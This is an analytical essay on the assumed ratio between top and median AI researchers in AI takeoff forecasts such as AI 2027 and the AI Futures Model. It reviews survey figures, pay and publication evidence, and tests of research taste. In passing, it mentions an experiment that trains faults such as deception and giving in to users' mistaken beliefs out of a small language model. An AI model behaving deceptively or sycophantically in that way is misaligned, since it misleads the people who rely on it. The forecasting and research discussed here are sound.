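# How much better is a top AI researcher than a median one? The ratios assumed in AI takeoff forecasts

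## What is the top-to-median ratio, and why do takeoff forecasts need one?

The top-to-median ratio (Q) is an estimate of how many times more a top AI researcher is worth than a median one, who falls in the middle when a company ranks its researchers by ability. Forecasters use it to study AI "takeoff", the period in which AI systems take over improving AI and progress may speed up as a result. They have to estimate how much faster research would go if every researcher were as good as the best human, and then how much faster it would go with AI systems better than that. Nobody has observed either situation. The gap between median and top human researchers is one of the few pieces of evidence available, so some forecasters estimate that gap and extrapolate from it.

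Two of the models compared here depend on such a ratio. The first, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), supplied the takeoff estimates for AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. The second is the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and describe in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The other models don't use one: Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023, his later work with Tom Houlden on software progress, and GATE, by the research organisation Epoch AI.

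### How AI research proceeds

Research on AI software is mostly experimental. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers to describe their work. They described a repeated cycle of forming a hypothesis, building an experiment, running it and reading the results. Six of them stressed planning and choosing hypotheses, but this part seemed quick from their descriptions. Coding and debugging took up most of the time, even for senior people.

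AI systems have since taken over much of that slow part. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce the research loop to two activities. Experiment implementation means coding, running and monitoring experiments. Experiment selection means having ideas, ranking them and working out what the results imply, and skill at it is called research taste. The line between the two activities is blurry in practice. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the research cycle into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It divides the work that needs taste more finely because people disagree about it.

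Computing power ("compute") limits the whole loop. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, one big training run takes most of a company's compute and the research teams share the rest. Each team tests ideas in miniature, fixes the bugs, tries the better ideas in a small training run, and then tries those that work in larger runs. While one team writes code, another team's experiments use the chips, so little compute is wasted. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine experiment throughput, which is how much experimental work the company completes in a given time. Taste determines how much the company learns from that work.

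### What a takeoff forecast predicts

A timelines forecast gives a date for a milestone, such as full automation of coding. A takeoff forecast starts at such a milestone and predicts how long the later ones take. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI reaches fully superhuman coding in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing then. Their median forecast is that superintelligence arrives about a year later. That would be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

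| Milestone | Meaning | Progress multiplier in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the coding work of the best human coder, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Matches the best human AI researcher at the whole job | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the best researcher's lead over the median | 250 |
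| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Far exceeds the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

The AI R&D progress multiplier is how many times faster a company improves its software with AI than without it, assuming it adds little compute either way. With a multiplier of 5, the company achieves in one week what would take five weeks without AI. With a multiplier of 250, it achieves nearly five years of human-only work in a week. The AI Futures Model calls this AI R&D uplift.

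To get a calendar forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long humans alone would need between two milestones and then apply the multiplier. If the SC is not already an SAR, they think humans would need about four years to get from one to the other. Dividing four years by a constant multiplier of 5 gives just under ten months, and dividing by 25 gives about two. In their simulation, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way, and the median time is 0.3 years, or just under four months.

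The two models define these milestones slightly differently. In AI 2027, an SC must field 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the company's top coder, on 5% of its compute. The AI Futures Model instead uses the Automated Coder (AC), which has a weaker efficiency requirement because it only has to replace the human coding staff. The AI Futures Project now describes the AC as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The SAR in AI 2027 must also meet the 30-fold requirements for speed and numbers, while the SAR in the AI Futures Model must match the top researcher's taste and make human researchers unnecessary.

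A forecaster needs the top-to-median ratio, Q, to specify how capable a SIAR is. "Twice the lead" is measured on a logarithmic scale, where doubling a gap means squaring a ratio. If the best researcher is worth 3 median ones, a SIAR is worth 9 of the best; if the best is worth 6 median ones, a SIAR is worth 36 of the best.

### Why copies and speed do not settle the matter

A company could run many copies of an AI researcher at high speed. Thirty times as many researchers working thirty times as fast would provide 900 times the labour, and a threefold or sixfold difference in quality seems minor by comparison.

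The standard economic model of research supports that view, because it measures research effort as one quantity to which everybody contributes more or less. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out what follows: some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible. (His own remedy tracks which research tasks AI can do at all, and needs no top-to-median ratio.)

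Limited compute is the main reason why more research labor doesn't make up for less skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder (SC) speeds up coding about 100-fold, yet they put the gain in overall progress at only 5-fold, because the company still has to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, while a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps, since they end up with the same two insights.

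Choosing better experiments gets around this limit, at least in principle. Kokotajlo and Lifland make this point in reply to a common objection, a version of Amdahl's law, that if some task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research as a whole can never go more than 10 times faster. That holds only for a fixed list of experiments. A company whose experiments are N times more valuable makes N times the progress, even if coding and running them take as long as before. The reply works only if much better experiments exist and a good judge can recognise them before running them.

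Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* disagreed about how much abundant AI labour could improve experiments. Some thought it could improve them significantly, for instance by making each one as informative as today's best. Others expected a small effect.

The statistical evidence is also unsettled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily cognitive labour can substitute for research compute. The two are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but strong complements in an alternative model that accounts for the growing compute demands of frontier experiments. If they are complements, more labour achieves little without more compute. This is also a problem for the taste argument, because choosing experiments is cognitive labour and the estimate does not separate it from coding. Forecasters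 who rely on taste have to argue that it multiplies what researchers get from the available compute, even though a shortage of compute limits what other labour can add.

Leaving out this assumption limits what a model can forecast. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, treats taste and engineering as one skill in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It therefore presents the model as one of timelines, not takeoff. According to METR, the AI Futures Model can cover takeoff because it has a second phase in which superhuman taste drives further acceleration.

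### Three quantities with one name

"How much better is a top researcher?" has at least three answers, and they can differ a lot for the same people. Suppose a lab has six researchers and enough compute for twelve experiments a month. A median researcher completes one experiment a month, which yields one unit of progress. A top researcher completes four, and each yields three units because she chooses experiments and interprets results better.

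When compute is plentiful, the top researcher produces 12 units for every 1 the median researcher produces, so Q is 12 as a ratio of individual output.

If the whole lab is staffed with six median researchers, they run six experiments, make 6 units of progress and leave half the compute idle. Six top researchers could run 24 experiments, but there is only enough compute for 12, which yield 36 units. Q is therefore 6 for the company's total research progress, but 3 for the value of an experiment chosen by a top researcher relative to one chosen by a median researcher.

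If this lab gets automated coders, median researchers can now fill all twelve slots, so the all-median lab makes 12 units while the all-top lab still makes 36. The ratio for total progress drops to 3, the same as the ratio for experiment value, although nobody's ability has changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason similarly when they estimate the size of the step from SAR to SIAR using their survey figure for experiment selection (3.25) instead of the one for total progress (6.25). The AI Futures Model's ratio of 3.7 is also for the value of each experiment chosen.

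The example assumes that six top researchers would find twelve different good experiments, which favors them. If they all chose the same few, the company-wide ratio would fall, but the ratio for a single pick would still be 3.

According to Epoch AI, superstar researchers at frontier labs earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but this pay gap doesn't measure how much better they are at research. Small differences in ability can produce a gap that large when one person's work reaches a huge market and several less able researchers together can't replace it.

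### Percentiles, standard deviations and the lognormal distribution

The AI Futures Model defines a "top" researcher as one at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best in a thousand. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely a group spreads around its average. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 84% of people fall below one SD above the average, and the 99.9th percentile is 3.09 SDs above it.

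Adult height roughly follows a bell curve, so each standard deviation (SD) adds the same number of centimetres. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so each SD multiplies the quantity by the same factor. This shape arises when a result depends on several skills whose effects multiply, so someone moderately better at each skill is far better overall.

A reader's summary posted beneath *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* sets out the model's assumption: human research taste is lognormal, the median researcher counts as 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile counts as 3.7. If $f$ is the factor for one SD, then

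$$f^{3.09} = 3.7, \qquad f = 3.7^{1/3.09} \approx 1.53.$$

So a researcher one SD above the median picks experiments worth about 1.53 times as much as the median researcher's, and at two SDs above, the ratio is 2.33 (arithmetic). At one SD below, it is about 0.65.

On these numbers, doubling a researcher's value works out to a gain of about 1.64 SDs, whether the researcher starts out mediocre or excellent. Kokotajlo and Lifland also equate a fixed multiplier with a fixed number of SDs, which lets a forecaster place an AI system on the human scale and extend that scale beyond the best humans.

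It also means that a ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which percentile counts as the top. If a company with a hundred researchers calls its best one "top", that person is near the 99th percentile, or 2.33 SDs above the median. On the same curve, that researcher is worth about 2.7 median researchers (arithmetic) instead of 3.7.

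## Where do the figures 6.25, 3.25 and 3.7 come from?

The figures 6.25 and 3.25 are median answers from a survey of eight people that Kokotajlo and Lifland ran for AI 2027. The AI Futures Model's developers also have answers from a second survey, of 12 people, but it is unclear whether the model's figure of 3.7 comes from that survey.

### The AI 2027 survey

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed some of their friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By their own paraphrase, they asked each friend how much faster research at the friend's company would go if everyone there were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person. Eight people answered, and their median answer was 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the answers.

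The figure of 3.25 is the same survey's median answer for experiment selection alone, leaving out engineering. The authors paraphrase only the overall question, so it is unclear how they asked respondents to separate taste from engineering, or whether they explained what they meant by taste.

If the effects of taste and of everything else, including engineering, multiply, dividing 6.25 by 3.25 leaves a factor of about 1.9 for everything else. Taste then makes up nearly two-thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale. This is a rough estimate, because the people who gave the middle answer to one question may not have done so on the other. But it suggests that respondents thought top researchers stood out more for their taste than for their engineering.

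The two decimal places make the figures look more precise than they are. The median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so 6.25 could come from answers of 5 and 7.5, or of 2.5 and 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland list the individual answers to a smaller poll they ran about compute, but report only the medians for this survey.

The rounding also varies. In the replies to objections, the overall ratio is "approximately" 6 and the ratio for taste is "about" 3. In the part about the SIAR, the overall ratio is "~6.5x". The 6.5 looks like loose rounding or a slip, and it doesn't affect the calculation there, which uses 3.25.

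### What respondents had to imagine

Nobody has worked at a company where everyone is as good as the best researcher, so the respondents had to guess. They had seen strong and average colleagues working side by side, and estimated from that what a company made up entirely of one or the other would achieve.

A company's top researchers may have advantages besides skill, such as seniority, first choice of projects and more compute. A respondent who compares what the best and the median colleague have achieved will count these advantages as ability. Some of them would disappear in a company where everyone was equally good, because not everyone can have the largest share of the compute. Counting them would therefore make the survey's ratio too high.

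But top researchers also make their colleagues more productive. A median researcher working on a project that a top colleague designed will seem better than she would in a company where nobody could have designed it. Respondents who forgot this would give too low a ratio. The published results don't show which error was larger.

The paraphrased question also doesn't mention compute, even though the ratio for the same researchers depends on how scarce compute is, as in the six-person lab. In their replies to objections, Kokotajlo and Lifland say the survey was about algorithmic progress on a fixed compute budget. If they told respondents this, everyone was at least imagining two companies with the same resources. But unequal resources would still have affected the careers that respondents had actually seen.

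The same passage describes the imaginary companies as containing "copies" of the median or best researcher. Copies of one person share that person's blind spots, so a company of copies differs from a company of different people who are equally good. Elsewhere, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a lack of diversity among AI researchers could slow research by anything from 5% to more than 70%. A respondent who pictured a thousand copies of one colleague could reasonably give a lower answer than one who pictured a thousand different people of the same quality.

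"Best" is ambiguous too, because a company's best engineer may not be its best judge of research ideas. A respondent could imagine everyone matching one outstanding all-rounder, or everyone matching the best person at their own job. The second would make the company stronger. The respondents also came from two companies, each with its own median and best.

Even "faster" can refer to a gain in speed or a gain in value. METR (2026) separates the two in a survey about the use of AI at work. Its example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard that would have taken much longer without it but isn't very important to her project. METR's impression is that respondents commonly think in terms of speed, and it expects this to overstate the gain in value. Among human researchers, speed could instead understate the difference in value. If a top researcher's main strength is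 choosing the right project, she may finish her work no sooner than anyone else and still contribute far more.

### How far to trust such estimates

Another survey suggests that estimates can depend heavily on the form of the question. In March 2024, five current or former employees of frontier AI companies imagined that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies, each working 30 times as fast. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, their estimates of how much faster AI progress would be ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. The same people also estimated the separate sources of that speed-up, such as debugging experiments before running them and setting better priorities. Multiplied together, those estimates came to about 14, almost three times as high as the mean of the direct estimates.

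Kokotajlo and Lifland find this unsurprising, given how uncertain the subject is and how little time respondents spent on it. The eight friends may have spent longer, but they answered the same kind of question.

The AI Futures Project is itself wary of relying on experts for the date of human-level AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether the question asked for probabilities or for years. The post also cites a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI assistance was speeding up their work. They were judging work they had just done themselves, which is presumably easier than judging how a company of imaginary colleagues would perform.

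### What eight answers can establish

If we generously treat the eight respondents as a random sample of researchers at frontier companies, we can calculate a confidence interval for the median answer among all such researchers without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

Each respondent's answer is equally likely to fall above or below the population median, like a coin toss. The range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest misses the population median only if at most one answer falls below it, or at most one falls above it. Eight coin tosses have 256 equally likely outcomes. Nine of them have at most one answer below the median, and another nine have at most one above. The chance that the range contains the population median is therefore

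$$1 - \frac{2(1+8)}{2^8} \approx 0.93.$$

With 12 answers, the range from the third to the tenth does slightly better:

$$1 - \frac{2(1+12+66)}{2^{12}} \approx 0.96.$$

Both results follow from arithmetic, and they show how little a small sample can rule out. With eight answers, a range with 93% coverage excludes only the highest and the lowest.

Nobody else can calculate the actual range without the individual answers, but the March 2024 survey gives a rough idea of how much such answers vary. Kokotajlo and Lifland represent its results with a lognormal distribution that has a median of 5 and 90% of its weight between 1.25 and 20. If the eight answers varied by the same proportion, a 95% interval for the population's median answer would run from about 3 to 12 for the 6.25 figure, and from about 1.7 to 6.4 for the 3.25 figure. These intervals would be narrower if the eight friends mostly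 agreed.

The original guess of 4 falls within the range of 3 to 12, so on this assumption the survey was only a weak reason to abandon it. Averaging the guess and the survey result on a logarithmic scale, with equal weight, would have given 5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge wide uncertainty when they use the overall figure of 6.25. They estimate that a real company, which already has some excellent people, would speed up 2.5-fold if everyone matched its best researcher, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 5. Since 2.5 is the square root of 6.25, squaring the ends of that range gives about 1.6 to 25 for the comparison in the survey. Part of that width may reflect doubt about taking the square root rather than about the ratio itself.

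None of this accounts for how the authors chose their respondents. The two authors forecast rapid AI progress, and their friends may be more likely than other researchers to share that outlook and may have discussed these questions with them before. Asking more friends would narrow the interval without correcting that bias. The median answer was well above the authors' own guess, so the respondents were at least not repeating it. That is slightly reassuring, but they could still be unrepresentative of researchers in general.

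Even a survey of every researcher at every frontier company would show only what they believe about the gap between top and median researchers. They could all be wrong in the same direction, for instance if they all remember a star colleague's successes better than her failed experiments.

### The origin of 3.7

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that its ratio for the value of experiments was already "explicitly estimated" in the AI 2027 model. The developers mention this while explaining why takeoff is slower in the new model. They attribute most of the change to a new estimate of how quickly AI systems improve at research taste, and little to the ratio between human researchers.

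The earlier estimate was 3.25, so somebody must have revised or replaced it. One possible reason is that "top" now means the 99.9th percentile, whereas the AI 2027 survey asked about the best person in a company without giving a percentile. If respondents had in mind the best of a hundred researchers, a ratio of 3.25 for that person works out to about 4.8 at the 99.9th percentile, assuming a lognormal curve. If they had in mind the best of a thousand, the ratio stays at 3.25. It works out to the new figure, 3.7, if the "best" researcher was about one in 370. That is a plausible size for a company's research staff, so the old and new figures are compatible, but this doesn't show that the developers got one from the other.

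The second survey is another possible source. In a reply beneath the post, one of the model's developers mentions results from 12 people and advises taking them with "a huge grain of salt". The developer uses these results to check whether taste rises at a steady rate between the median researcher and the top one. That check also needs an estimate for the 90th percentile, so the respondents presumably compared researchers at several levels. This improves on the first survey, because it tests whether people give a smaller ratio when the gap is smaller. The developer gives one result for a population of 1,000 researchers and another for a population of 100, which suggests that this survey also did not specify how rare a "top" researcher is.

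The reply doesn't give the wording of the question, identify the 12 respondents, report the spread of their answers or connect those answers to the figure of 3.7. That figure could be the survey's median, an adjusted version of it, or the developers' judgment after looking at both surveys. The post says that only some of the model's parameters rest on empirical data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses", which readers can change if they disagree. It doesn't say which kind this ratio is.

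For the same reason, the closeness of 3.25 and 3.7 is only weak evidence for either figure. If 3.7 is an adjustment of 3.25, the two figures are one estimate. If 3.7 comes from the 12 answers, some of those people may also have answered the first survey. Even two separate groups could have produced figures this close by chance, because samples of this size can vary a lot.

### Whether a weak survey beats none

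Kokotajlo and Lifland also used two informal polls to estimate how research depends on compute, one on Twitter with 185 responses and one on Slack with six AI safety researchers. They say these polls have wide error bars but are "better than nothing". The same defence could be made for the survey of eight friends, who had at least worked at the companies in question. Without that survey, Kokotajlo and Lifland would have used their own guess.

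Besides the survey, their reasons for believing that the gap is large include their observations of researchers at AI companies, conversations with them, and differences in pay. The observations and conversations may overlap heavily with the survey, since the respondents were friends who worked at such companies.

In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they regard as unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from conclusively. They also explain that Kokotajlo chose some of the parameters and Lifland chose others, because they didn't have time to estimate each one independently. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland says that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of milestones in the AI 2027 story, but that the timelines and takeoff forecasts were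 otherwise mainly "an explanation of our reasoning".

The figures 6.25 and 3.25 record what a few well-placed people thought about their colleagues, and they let readers see which assumption a forecast depends on. "Better than nothing" is a fair description of them and a reasonable defence of using them as a starting point, but it doesn't justify preferring 6.25 to 4 or 10. A forecaster who uses the survey therefore has good reason to run the calculation with 4 and 10 too.

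## Does other evidence support ratios of this size?

Researchers differ enormously in what they earn and how much they publish, but it is much less clear how much they differ in choosing experiments. Pay and publication counts are mainly evidence about individual output, the largest of the three ratios in the six-person lab. Tests in which researchers judge or propose research ideas come closer to measuring the value of a chosen experiment, but they don't show how much better the best person's choices are than the median person's.

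### Pay

Kokotajlo and Lifland cite differences in pay as one reason to think that top researchers are far better than median ones. Epoch AI estimates that annual pay in AI research runs from about $50,000 for postdocs (junior university researchers) to over $30 million for superstars at frontier labs, a gap of about 600-fold. These are ballpark estimates, and the one for superstars comes from news reports. They also span two labour markets, universities and frontier labs. The median researcher in a takeoff forecast works at a frontier lab and earns something like a million dollars a year, so the relevant gap in pay is closer to 30-fold.

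A small gap in ability can produce even a 30-fold gap in pay, an effect the economist Sherwin Rosen called the "superstar effect". Epoch AI gives the example of the 2012 Olympic 100-metre final, where Usain Bolt finished 0.12 seconds ahead of the silver medallist and got far more of the reward. Pay is also more unequal in jobs where one person's work can reach many people. An actor at the 90th percentile of earnings makes 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

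For example, suppose an AI company has room for one more researcher on a project. A median researcher would add $30 million a year to revenue, and a star would add $60 million. Median researchers are plentiful at $1 million each, so the company has no reason to pay one of them more. But it could pay the star up to $31 million and still do as well as it would by hiring the median researcher. If rival companies bid for her, her pay could approach that limit, which is 31 times the median researcher's pay, even though she is only twice as productive.

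Companies pay top researchers partly for things other than research ability. Epoch AI points out that these researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and that many also manage teams. Labs that think they are racing for an enormous prize may also pay almost anything for a slight edge. If a 100-fold pay gap reflected a 100-fold gap in quality, simulating a top researcher might speed up research far more than simulating an average one. Epoch AI thinks the gap in quality may be much smaller, though it doubts that belief in an intelligence explosion depends much on the size of the gap.

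Pay can also understate differences between researchers. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on an ecology blog, summarises the pay structure that the physicist criticised in the 1950s, in which the best researcher in a laboratory typically earned only 50% to 100% more than the average one while producing at least ten times as much. The spread of pay among researchers has probably grown more since then than the spread of ability, probably because bidding wars have replaced rigid salary scales. Neither a small pay gap nor a large one can therefore supply a value for Q.

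### Published output

Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, measured researchers' output by their publications and found that some produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ much less in how fast they do simpler things, such as running a mile or speaking.

Shockley's ratio of 50 compares the most productive people with the least productive, not with the median. If output is lognormal and the two groups are equally far from the median, the top-to-median ratio is the square root of 50, or about 7. The survey's figure of 6.25 for total research progress is similar, but it describes a whole company with limited compute rather than individuals.

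Shockley explained the wide spread by treating a paper as the result of eight steps, each of which a researcher may fail to complete. The researcher has to think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper to a journal, and persist with the changes the journal wants. The chance of finishing a paper is the product of the chances of completing each step. A researcher who is 50% better than average at every step therefore produces

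$$1.5^8 \approx 25.6$$

times as much as the average researcher. Nobody in this example is extraordinary at anything. By the same arithmetic, being 3.7 times as productive takes an advantage of only about 18% at each step.

In this model, a huge gap in output can include a modest gap in taste. Three of the eight steps look like research taste: thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, and deciding when to stop. For the researcher who produces 26 times as much, being 50% better at each of those three accounts for a factor of $1.5^3$, or about 3.4. This is close to 3.25 and 3.7 only by coincidence, since the 50% is a made-up number. Two of the other steps involve dealing with journals, which hardly matters inside a company that keeps its methods secret.

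A decade later, Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, returned to Shockley's data on large laboratories in government, industry and universities. In a typical distribution, more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, and a very small fraction wrote a large share of the papers.

Some of that inequality would appear even if everyone were equally able. If researchers each ran ten experiments in four years, and each experiment had a 10% chance of leading to a paper, the median researcher would publish one paper. About 35% would publish nothing, matching Zener's "more than a third", and roughly one in 600 would publish five or more. A manager comparing records would then see a fivefold difference in productivity between equally able people. But by the same calculation, the luckiest 7% would write only about 23% of the papers, which falls short of a "major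 fraction", so Zener's researchers probably did differ in something besides luck.

Differences in researchers' success need not come from ability. Readers of the blog post on Shockley suggest that successful researchers attract money and collaborators, which bring further success. The blogger concedes that this may be the right explanation, but says he prefers the eight steps because they are more hopeful and more useful to him. Readers also point out that collaboration lets people make up for their weak steps, and that a senior scientist may put his name to work that depended on many other people's technical skill. A company staffed only with copies of that scientist would have nobody to do the technical work.

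Citations should measure the value of a scientist's work better than a count of papers does, because they give more weight to influential work. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) says people sometimes claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times more citations over their careers than the other 90%. If that means five times as many per person, a lognormal curve with that much inequality puts the 99.9th-percentile scientist at about 17 times the median (our calculation). If it means five times as many in total, the ratio is about 1,000, which surely reflects fame more than skill.

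The AI Futures Model assumes far less inequality than either reading. On its curve for research taste, the top tenth of researchers account for about 20% of the total value and are worth, on average, about 2.2 times as much as the rest (arithmetic). This would be a cautious figure, but only if citations measured the same thing as taste.

The informal review behind the 80,000 Hours article covers how much people *predictably* differ. Forecasts should use predictable differences too, because a company can't pick out in advance the researchers who will turn out to be lucky. 80,000 Hours concludes that differences in performance can be very important, and that some people often underestimate them while others often oversell them.

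Even a perfect measure of predictable output would give the wrong ratio for the step from SAR to SIAR. A count of papers or programs rises when someone works faster, writes better or has more assistants. But the value of the experiment a researcher chooses depends on what the company learns from it, and an experiment that rules out a bad idea can save a lot of compute without producing a paper. Patent counts, which Shockley also found to be lognormal, have the same weakness.

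### Judging research proposals

To measure taste directly, a study has to separate choosing research from carrying it out. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, did this by asking people to judge proposals that nobody had yet carried out. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. The judges were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Each proposal received scores from 1 to 5 from four of them, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

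Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
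| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement rose clearly above chance only among people who felt strongly confident after talking, reaching 68% in just 58 comparisons. It was 83% when those people also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, but only 18 comparisons met both conditions. In a larger set of pairs, made by matching proposals written for different questions, agreement was 79%.

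Agreement of 53% is compatible with judges having real research taste. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two equally good judges make independent errors, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 53% then implies that each judge is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% implies 80%. The proposals were also hard to tell apart. One model wrote them all, an AI agent selected the better ones, and about 72% of the researchers' scores were 2s or 3s.

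The disagreements suggest that taste isn't a single quantity. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work.

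Running the experiment could show whose expectations were right, so this part of taste is measurable in principle, but an experiment can't show how much weight novelty deserves. This limit may matter less for takeoff forecasts, because a company trying to raise its software efficiency has a clearer goal than the field of AI safety. Researchers at the company could still disagree about whether to pursue a small gain now or a larger one in two years.

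TASTE also provides rough evidence on whether some researchers judge ideas better than others. Before discussion, the ten researchers' rates of agreement with their peers ranged from 45% to 61%. With 12 to 53 comparisons per person, chance alone would produce a spread at least that wide, so the data don't show that any of them was better than the rest. They also don't show that the ten were equally good. A researcher with outstanding taste might agree with her colleagues less often than an ordinary one because she sees value in ideas that they miss.

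The finished benchmark has the same problem. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and gave clearly different scores, and one person supplied about 40% of these reference answers. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would match the answers 77% of the time, although the estimate ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they keep. The AI models scored from 41% to 60%, and only the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, did better than chance, by a narrow margin. These scores measure how well a model predicts human preferences. They would measure taste only if somebody showed that the preferred proposals lead to better results.

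Another reason a test with two options can't reveal a ratio like 3.7 is that someone who picks at random gets the better option half the time, so a perfect judge can do at most twice as well. Against a median judge who is right 62% of the time, the limit is 1/0.62, or about 1.6. For a top researcher's experiments to be worth 3.7 times as much as a median researcher's, she has to choose from a longer list or think of experiments that other people wouldn't have put on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland count having ideas as part of taste, and it may be the most important part.

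### Testing the ideas themselves

Baig and colleagues mention two papers that try to measure research taste by comparing judgments of ideas with the results of later experiments, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) and *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). A more recent experiment tested ideas from 28 human researchers and scored the results, which sounds like the evidence needed to estimate a top-to-median ratio.

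In that experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave each researcher up to eight hours to devise a way to train a particular fault, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, out of a small language model. The researchers averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults the project covered. They submitted 30 ideas in total for seven faults. Chen and colleagues implemented every idea and trained the model with it three times. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, so they had to rely on their judgment of what would work.

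For three of the seven faults, every human idea scored zero. The scoring was strict, so even an idea that helped somewhat could score zero. It had to improve the model on every one of three to five safety tests without damaging the model's general abilities. Still, these people had chosen faults they knew about, and many of their predictions of success were evidently wrong.

Chen and colleagues plot the score of each idea, but the main text doesn't quantify the spread among the 28 researchers. The study's design wouldn't support a top-to-median ratio anyway. If the median idea scores zero, the ratio of any successful idea to the median is infinite, which isn't useful in a forecast. Almost every researcher also contributed only one idea (30 ideas from 28 people), so a good score could come from an excellent researcher or from an ordinary one who had an unusually good idea.

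The same experiment also provides some evidence about when taste matters. Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on the faults by repeatedly proposing and testing methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, since they could learn from their failures and their best result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A more informative comparison is between 30 further runs in which the agents started from one of the human ideas and 30 runs in which they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

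So a good starting idea was worth little when an agent could test each idea with about half an hour of training on one chip. Taste should matter more when every experiment takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to show up only in long runs, and they suggest training AI systems to forecast which methods will work so that researchers can save those runs for the best candidates. The ratio between top and median researchers in choosing experiments therefore probably depends on how much a wrong choice wastes and how quickly the researcher finds out, rather than being fixed.

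### How wide a range remains

Publication and citation records give a rough range for the top-to-median ratio in individual output. Shockley's fifty-fold gap implies a ratio of about 7, and the milder reading of the citation claim implies about 17. To estimate the ratio for the value of a chosen experiment, a forecaster has to guess how much of the gap comes from taste. On a logarithmic scale, taste's share would be three-eighths if the eight steps in Shockley's model contribute equally, or nearly two-thirds on the AI 2027 survey's figures. Those shares give a ratio of about 2 to 6 for a researcher who is outstanding overall (arithmetic). The ratio would be somewhat higher for the best judge of experiments, who need not be the most productive researcher.

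The surveyed 3.25 and the AI Futures Model's 3.7 both fall inside that range. The ratio for a company's total progress should lie between the ratio for the value of a chosen experiment and the ratio for individual output, as it does in the six-person lab. It could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 17, which includes 6.25. None of the published figures is unreasonable, but figures half as large or nearly twice as large would fit the evidence about equally well. Luck and unequal resources inflate the records that produced the range, so the true ratio for chosen experiments could also be below 2, and the direct tests of taste can't rule that out.

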